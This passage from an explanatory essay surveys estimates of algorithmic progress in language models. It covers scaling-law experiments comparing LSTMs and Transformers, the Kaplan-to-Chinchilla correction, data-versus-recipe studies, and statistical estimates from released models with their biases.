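Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best result at each amount of compute. They found a = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and q = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The exponent 1 − p/q is therefore 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The table applies the formula to these constants.

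| LSTM training compute (FLOP) | Removable loss | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Only the first row is within the range of the LSTM experiments. The formula also implies that the two curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. Someone who could run only tiny experiments might therefore have rejected the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other valuable methods may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries them at a large scale.

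Most of the other changes they tested seem to save about the same share of compute at every size. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and replacing AdamW with SGD also left the exponent almost unchanged. But even a small difference in the exponent adds up over a long extrapolation. With the published constants, the modern version's advantage over the Retro Transformer would grow from 1.1× at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 2× at 10²² FLOP.

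Gains can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) carefully tuned ten optimizers and compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, which include the speedrun's Muon, were 1.4 times faster than AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times faster for the largest. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, partly because they compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned old one.

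### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a larger compute budget can train a larger model, use more text, or both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of the extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and the amount of text about equally, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the earlier rule was wrong because Kaplan's team used small models, did not count some parameters, and kept the warm-up phase of training at a fixed length.

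Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate how much compute this mistake wastes, without training any models. With 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule gives 5 billion parameters and about 320 billion tokens. The larger model is trained on too little text, so its removable loss is 0.54, compared with 0.45 for the smaller one. The Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 0.54 with about 3.4 times less compute.

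| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, near the scale of Kaplan's experiments. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is why the correction took two years. The mistake had little effect until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

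The general formula for f also applies here when compute budgets are very large. The Kaplan model's loss then comes mostly from the shortage of text and falls as C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) under the Chinchilla rule. The gain therefore grows as C^0.51, more than tripling with each tenfold increase in compute. All of this assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule, but for many models it is unclear which rule they used.

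### The reconstructed total

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues had to assume an amount of compute for each year. They used the trend for notable AI models, whose compute grew 4.1-fold a year and reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. Extrapolating their curves to that point gives the following gains over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
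|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes treated as independent of scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times larger, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from better data, omitted techniques or errors in the extrapolation. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, compared with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density about every two years. On these figures, someone training very small models gained less from algorithms than from better chips.

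The reconstructed total has changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives 6,930 instead of 3,360. An earlier summary from MIT FutureTech, where most of them work, extrapolates to 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. All three attribute around 90% of the gains to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation, which depends heavily on the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents. If Gundlach and colleagues widen or narrow this gap by 25% while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they hold the curve's coefficient fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more reasonable, because fixing the coefficient also changes the loss at scales they measured.

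The statistical error of the fits is much smaller than 25% of the gap. The main risk is that better settings would change the slopes. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Tuning also matters for newer designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, differences between architectures can nearly disappear once researchers tune every model carefully. At 8 billion parameters, a carefully tuned standard Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's version with the same data and compute budget.

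Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, because it uses experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about training runs 100,000 times larger. The LSTM curve has to extend even further. If an LSTM needs 1,300 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. No one knows whether an LSTM would keep improving at the same rate up to that scale.

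The total also depends on which method the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP applies to. Either choice gives a correct total, but the totals differ because the methods' curves have different slopes. The formula for f takes C as the old method's compute and, with the published constants for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, gives a combined gain of about 230 for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The reported gains of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, which fits those constants only if the budget is the Transformer's compute. The total of 3,360 is therefore how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 model with that budget. A developer who already had 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for an LSTM could have cut compute by a factor of only about 600, or 1.8-fold a year.

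### Fast progress and no progress from the same models

Because efficiency gains can vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token, so it can have more parameters without more calculation per token. The researchers assume this makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary "dense" Transformer at every scale.

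The developer's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The fitted curves imply that this gain grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is now the Transformer's compute, so a 4.1-fold yearly increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.64. The table starts this gain at an arbitrary 1,000. The gain over a dense Transformer is always 2.

| Year | Compute relative to the first year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
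|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. The number in the third column keeps growing because an LSTM really would fall further behind each year. But no one is still deciding whether to use an LSTM, and the column would be a poor guide to how much next year's methods will improve on this year's.

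In practice, progress against the dense Transformer is probably not zero either, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models seems to grow with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports, from more than 300 trained models, that the gain over a dense model rises as a power of training compute. A 17.5-billion-parameter model designed with the resulting formula was more than 7 times as efficient as a comparable dense model. If this is right, the fixed factor of 2 understates the gain at large scales, and even more of the total depends on compute.

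Holding compute fixed shows how much of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, does this with figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, but only 155-fold for a training run fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. If future gains are similar, a limit on training compute would also slow the progress that people usually attribute to algorithms alone.

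### Seven years of models and seven years of data

These experiments measure the loss on a fixed collection of text, so they can't show how much developers gained by choosing better text. Beren argues that most of the progress came from better text. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs far better than Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, even though the two have almost the same architecture and training method. He credits Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes a lot of artificial text resembling the mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions in standard tests. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI developers.

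Beren described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposed a direct test, which was to train an old and a new model design on both old and new data with the same compute. He expected the data to matter much more than the design. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published such an experiment. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and combined every recipe with every dataset. The recipes, which covered the network's design, optimizer and settings, ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly published model. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model.

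Patel and Han scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because a loss measured on one dataset is a poor way to compare models trained on different datasets. They varied the training compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and estimated how much less compute the newer recipes and datasets needed to reach the same score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
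|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Newer dataset | 12 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better data therefore saved about three times as much compute as better models. As in the ablations, the combined gain is much smaller than 44, the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han nevertheless consider the two mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But that calculation uses scores from a single run of each combination at one compute budget, and effects on scores can add fairly well even when savings in compute do not multiply.

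The result for data depends on the test used. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Most of the Pile's specialized material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions, and a test of programming or legal knowledge might have reversed the order. Patel and Han also left out text written by paid experts and text generated by other models, which Beren considers the two most important sources for recent systems, so the factor of 12 may be too low in this respect.

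The model recipes may also have been at a disadvantage because Patel and Han mostly tuned the learning rate, used GPT-2's method of dividing text into tokens throughout, and fixed each passage at 2,048 tokens. Gundlach estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun that methods improved by about 1.6 times a year with the data held fixed, compared with 1.24 in Patel and Han's experiments. Speedrun contestants tuned every detail for one target, while Patel and Han used recipes that developers had designed for larger models.

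### Whether better data would help large models as much

A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is about a millionth of a large modern training run, and the value of careful data selection may fall with scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this in models that match images with captions. When training used 32 million examples, keeping only the best 10 to 20% of the data gave the best results and keeping 40% gave the worst. With 640 million examples, the order reversed, because the model had seen the small selection so many times that it had little left to learn from it. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the stronger claim that, with enough compute, developers should not filter the data at all.

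Patel and Han expect something similar. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from nearly anything useful. But larger datasets become more valuable as training compute grows. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run two and a half times larger would use up OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens and have to start repeating them. The gain from newer data might therefore rise or fall with scale, depending on whether filtering or quantity matters more.

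Experiments on larger models would help settle this, since records of past models rarely separate the effects of data from those of methods. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Gopher, a family of DeepMind models from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter sees no obvious algorithm that could explain this and counts it as evidence of unpublished improvements in method. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation is possible, because the three families differ in both data and methods.

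### How much architecture contributed

Byrnes gets a low estimate for architecture by multiplying the gains from known improvements. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the small components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. The product is less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, close to Patel and Han's 24% a year for model recipes. Epoch AI makes a similar point by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If progress were 10-fold a year, the newer model's methods would have to be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

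The main weakness of such a sum is that it includes only the improvements someone has thought to measure. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a critic names more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the ablations did not cover. A co-author of the paper replies that these came after the period it studies, which ends in 2023. The speedrun gives a better check because it includes every improvement that contestants could find. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, it implies a factor of about 27 over seven years. Byrnes's total is therefore probably too low for a small model, although some of the speedrun's tricks may not work at larger scales.

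The strength of the case for data depends on what one measures. Better training data may greatly improve a model's answers to test questions while barely affecting its loss, which measures how well it predicts a fixed collection of text. One reader made this point in the discussion of Beren's essay, but also argued in the same comment that if algorithms explain all but a factor of 3 of the 22,000-fold gain, data can have contributed at most that factor. That doesn't follow, because both figures are based on loss. A co-author of the paper agreed that it concerns only loss, and added that it doesn't show that data fills the remaining gap. The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, since changes in architecture and scaling could explain most of the fall in loss, and better data much of the rise in test scores.

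Data and algorithms are also hard to separate in principle. Another of Byrnes's commenters argues that artificial training text should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games it played against itself. Collections of problems with checkable answers also became much more valuable once developers learned to train language models on them by trial and error.

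Patel and Han caution against concluding from the factor of 3.7 that research on models mattered little, because much of that research made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and changes to normalization, starting parameters and memory use have removed many of these obstacles. In their own experiment, their version of the GPT-3 recipe showed mild instability on one dataset. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD once it processed more than 128 examples at a time, although SGD reduces a small model's training efficiency by a factor of only 1.67.

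A small experiment shows little or no benefit from such changes, because the old method still works at that scale. Byrnes gives the example of long texts. The original Transformer could in principle process a passage of any length, but beyond a fairly low limit its memory needs left the chips almost idle. Later designs made long passages practical by storing much less information about each earlier token. Byrnes considers these changes very important but does not know how to express them as a multiple of compute.

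## Statistical estimates from released models

Experiments can isolate the effect of one change, but few researchers can afford to run them at the scale of current models. Analysts can instead use data on released models. They use each model's training compute, performance and release date to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. This approach covers large models and includes improvements that developers never published. But developers' methods and budgets were not randomly assigned, which makes the effect of any one change harder to isolate. Most of these estimates also include gains from better training data, so they measure software progress rather than algorithmic progress alone.

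Analysts estimate algorithmic progress from released models in two ways. Some fit an equation to all the models, with release date as one of its terms. Others fit a line through only the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute.

### Adding the calendar year to a scaling law

The equation method began with image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) wanted to avoid using a fixed target, as Hernandez and Brown had, because the result depends on how hard the target is. Better methods seem to matter little if an old network can reach the target with a little more compute, but they seem to explain everything if the target is so hard that the old network might need an arbitrarily large amount. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten.

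They instead fitted one equation to about a hundred networks tested on ImageNet. It treats accuracy as the product of two fractions, one rising with effective compute and the other with effective data. Apart from a constant, the first fraction depends on

0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

The rate of progress is calculated from the ratio of two fitted numbers, the effect of a year of time (0.159) and the effect of compute (0.154). One year of progress is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. This is close to the paper's main result, a halving time of nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5-fold a year. If the fit underestimates the effect of compute, the rate comes out too high.

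Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the gain in accuracy among its causes, which is difficult because each cause's share depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and that more compute alone would have raised it to 60% and better methods alone to 65%. Compute gets 10 points and methods 20 if compute is added first, but each gets 15 if methods are added first. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives compute 12.5 points and methods 17.5. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, reports that by this rule compute and algorithms each account for about 45% of progress in image recognition and larger datasets for about 10%.

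Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. In the scaling law given earlier, they replace the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities, which grow with the calendar year Y even if the real ones stay the same:

L = E + A/(N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))ᵅ + B/(D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)))ᵝ

Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the growth rates of effective model size and effective data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

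Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and found the information they needed for 231. They measured performance by the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

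The 22,000-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain extrapolates this trend from 2014 to 2023. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, while a factor of 22,000 requires 7.5 months. The ends of the 95% interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues caution that they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and that their results are not good evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one.

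The interval has since widened. In an Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a range of 1.5 to 64-fold a year based on updated data, with the same central estimate of about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, which matches the original interval and so understates the uncertainty.

The equation also gives poor estimates for individual inventions. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term for the Transformer, they found that the architecture cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. For a smaller budget of 10²² FLOP they found a factor of 6.6, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a factor of 352 at about that scale from their experiments. The equation gives every design the same exponents, so it cannot represent an advantage that grows strongly with compute. The year term may absorb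 part of that advantage, making it look like steady progress by the whole field.

Developers also used more compute almost every year, which makes the effects of time and compute hard to separate. If every model from 2015 had used 10 units of compute and every model from 2016 had used 20, no equation could separate the two effects. The fit therefore depends on models with unusually large or small compute budgets for their date. In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the researchers say more such models would help substantially. Training models for this purpose would not fully solve the problem, because methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down.

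### A line through the cheapest models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the simpler approach. Scher measured performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. For each of several scores, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. If the least training compute needed to score 30 points was 100 units one January and 10 units the next, the requirement fell tenfold in a year.

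For models from 2023 to 2025, the median of these rates is 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged their logarithms, giving more weight to the more reliable scores, and got about 60-fold a year. After considering other evidence, Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold a year at 50 points to 30,000-fold a year at 45 points. Short intervals between models and uncertain compute figures can produce such extremes. If an analyst underestimates the newer model's compute by half, the error multiplies the yearly rate by 1.4 when the older model came out two years earlier, but by 2¹², or 4,096, when it came out one month earlier.

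Real differences between developers have the same effect, as in the earlier example of GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, in February 2025, and scored in the same range with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Anthropic was already more efficient than xAI, but the order of the releases made the difference look like a tenfold gain in a week, which would compound to a factor of 10⁵² over a year.

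One commenter therefore objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. The developers of both are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. When Scher removed the two models, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable because apparently minor choices changed the answer so much, and suggested giving one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

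Two other features of the method tend to raise the estimated rate. It selects the lowest compute figure at each step, which favors models with underestimated compute. Developers of newer models have also had more opportunity to train for the tests in the index. Despite these objections, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

Even within one family, Alibaba's Qwen, the estimate depends heavily on which models are compared. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with a smaller Qwen3 model released about seven and a half months later, which scored higher and took about 11 times less training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given score would fall 47-fold a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares the generations up to Qwen2.5 and estimates about 4-fold a year, with high uncertainty because there are so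 few comparisons. It leaves out Qwen3, whose documentation mentions distillation. The Qwen3 model in Scher's comparison also reasons at length before answering, so it needs more compute in use. Distillation and longer reasoning both reduce the training compute needed to match an older model, but neither shows that the best methods for building a new leading model improved 47-fold.

Comparing two models trained with similar compute gives a rate closer to the lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's essay uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in earlier GPT models to convert this improvement into a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year.

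### Six answers from one set of tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues applied several methods to much the same data, so their study shows how far the method alone can change the result. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the equation

score = σ(s × (C − T))

where C is the model's capability, T is the test's difficulty and s controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. An easy test can then connect two old models and a hard test two new ones, even though no single test is useful for all four.

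Ho, Denain and colleagues' main estimate of about 6-fold a year also requires a value for k, which is how much capability increases when compute is multiplied by a given factor. They measured k within three families of Llama models, because the members of a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. Each family contains only four models. The first two generations of Llama give rates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. They are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

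They then varied the method.

| How they estimated the effect of compute | Which models set the trend | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Llama families | The most capable at release | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Within Llama families | The most efficient for their capability | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Across all models | The most capable at release | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Across all models | The most efficient for their capability | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
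| Across all models, together with release date | All models | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| No estimate needed | The cheapest to reach each level | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

The estimates in the third and fourth rows are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. The fit in the fifth row includes the release date to try to correct for this, and the estimate jumps to 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues prefer the comparison within families because it holds methods constant, but it leaves little data, so its range is wide.

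The main analysis excluded distilled models because the compute for their final training run does not include the compute used to train the larger model they were distilled from. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6 to 5. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often do not disclose whether they used it.

### Differences between developers

All these calculations blur a distinction between progress that spreads through the field and an advantage that one developer keeps. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate them using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted

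ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction. The period term is the same for every model released in one of three periods, the developer term is the same for every model from one company, and the remainder is specific to each model. Ten times the compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, which would move a score from 50% to about 69%. Dividing the other terms by the effect of compute turns each of them into a multiple of compute.

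Shared progress between the first period and the last amounted to a factor of 7.5 in total. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over 19 months apart, so this comes to about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, even though they used a different test and covered different years.

Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft used compute 61 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

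Part of this "secret sauce" may be data or distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and larger teacher models among a developer's techniques. Part may also be specialization in the subject being tested. The factor of 41 rises to 186 on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

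Such gaps explain why trend lines through the models that need the least compute can be so steep. If a developer with a 61-fold advantage releases its first small model, the compute needed for some score may fall abruptly even though no one has discovered anything that month. In the same data, the compute needed for a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. A major developer's model first reached that score in January 2023, and the data end 26 months later, so the requirement fell at least 6-fold a year among major developers and at least 60-fold a year with small ones included. Including small developers is enough to raise the estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues' main figure to the top of Scher's range.

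### When methods and budgets are related

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assume in their equation that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can severely bias the estimated rate of progress, because developers choose their budgets after seeing how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods may find it easier to justify a huge training run, or it may already be ahead of its competitors and see no need for one.

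A small example shows both effects. Suppose a model's score rises by one point with every doubling of effective compute. A small and a large developer each release one model a year. In the second year, both double their training compute and become twice as efficient, so the true rate of algorithmic progress is 2-fold a year. In both years, one developer's methods are twice as efficient as the other's. The analyst sees only the compute, the scores and the dates.

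| Developer and year | Training compute | Score if the large developer has better methods | Score if the small developer has better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first year | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large, first year | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small, second year | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Large, second year | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the large developer has better methods. In the first year, it has two more doublings of compute than the small developer and scores 3 points higher, so the analyst concludes that each doubling adds 1.5 points. Over the next year, the small developer doubles its compute and gains 2 points. The analyst attributes 1.5 of those points to compute and the remaining 0.5 to a year of progress. That 0.5 equals the gain from a third of a doubling, so the analyst estimates progress at a factor of 1.26 a year, below the true rate of 2.

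If the small developer has better methods, two doublings of compute appear to add only 1 point, or 0.5 each. The small developer again gains 2 points, of which 0.5 seem to come from compute and 1.5 from a year of progress. At 0.5 points per doubling, those 1.5 points equal three doublings, so the analyst reports 8-fold a year. In both cases the equation fits all four scores perfectly, so the analyst could not tell from the fit that anything was wrong.

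Whitfill proves the general result for a simplified equation that contains only the training data. The estimated rate is too low if developers with better methods for their year tend to use more data. It is too high if they tend to use less, as long as the negative relationship is not too strong. He also simulates this bias with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' study. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between methods and data produces an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produces 93%. Both estimates depend on how much he assumes methods vary.

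The published rate may be too high. In experiments that keep methods fixed, the exponent β for training data is around 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the rate is the effect of time divided by the effect of data, Whitfill calculates that it could be overstated about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, which is equivalent to progress of only 1.12-fold a year.

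Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. A rate of 1.12 is also hard to reconcile with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which methods improved about 1.6-fold a year with the training data held fixed. The full ninefold correction is therefore probably too large. Still, Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's essay, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

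The same problem affects almost any estimate from released models. Measuring the effect of compute within one model family avoids some of it, because the methods do not vary, but estimating how methods change over time still requires comparing different developers. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, analysts could look for events that changed developers' budgets without changing their methods.

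### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress. Scher asks how much less compute a later developer needs to repeat a result, so it makes sense to include distillation and anything else that a stronger model makes possible. Frontier progress is harder to observe because measuring it directly would require training a model with old methods and today's largest budget, and few developers would pay for that.

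Analysts can only approximate frontier progress, for example by following the most capable models and subtracting the estimated effect of compute. This gives lower rates, such as the 6-fold and 2.7-fold a year in Ho, Denain and colleagues' study. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models in their data to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the leading models of the first and last periods. Shared progress of 7.5-fold is small by comparison, but it could still be valuable to a developer that cannot increase its budget.

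The difference between 3-fold and 60-fold a year is not good evidence that progress suddenly accelerated after 2023, because the studies measure different things. The older ones measure the loss on a fixed text, while the newer ones use tests on which post-training and carefully chosen data also raise scores. A study of recent models can also give a low rate. Epoch AI's essay lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3-fold a year (interval 2 to 40), which includes some gains from post-training.

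The table converts halving times and totals into yearly factors. Only the first row concerns image recognition.

| Source | Period of the models | Quantity measured | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Compute for a given accuracy on ImageNet | Scaling law with a year term | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | Scaling law with a year term | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%), later 1.5 to 64 |
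| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Compute for a given capability, most capable models | Effect of compute measured within model families | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | Regression with period and developer terms | about 3.5 | none for the yearly rate |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Compute to repeat a given index score (catch-up) | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2 to 200 (80%), around a judgment of 20 |
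| Epoch AI | Recent models | All training compute, including post-training | Judgment after reviewing other estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

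## Prices, reasoning models and developers' own figures

Statistical estimates of progress rely on figures for training compute that developers often keep secret, but prices are public. Customers usually pay for a language model by the token, so researchers can track what it costs to reach a fixed score on a test. This cost reflects the computation needed to run a model, not to train one, as well as the price of chips and the seller's profit margin. To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from falling prices, researchers have to remove the effects of other causes.

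### Splitting a falling price into its causes

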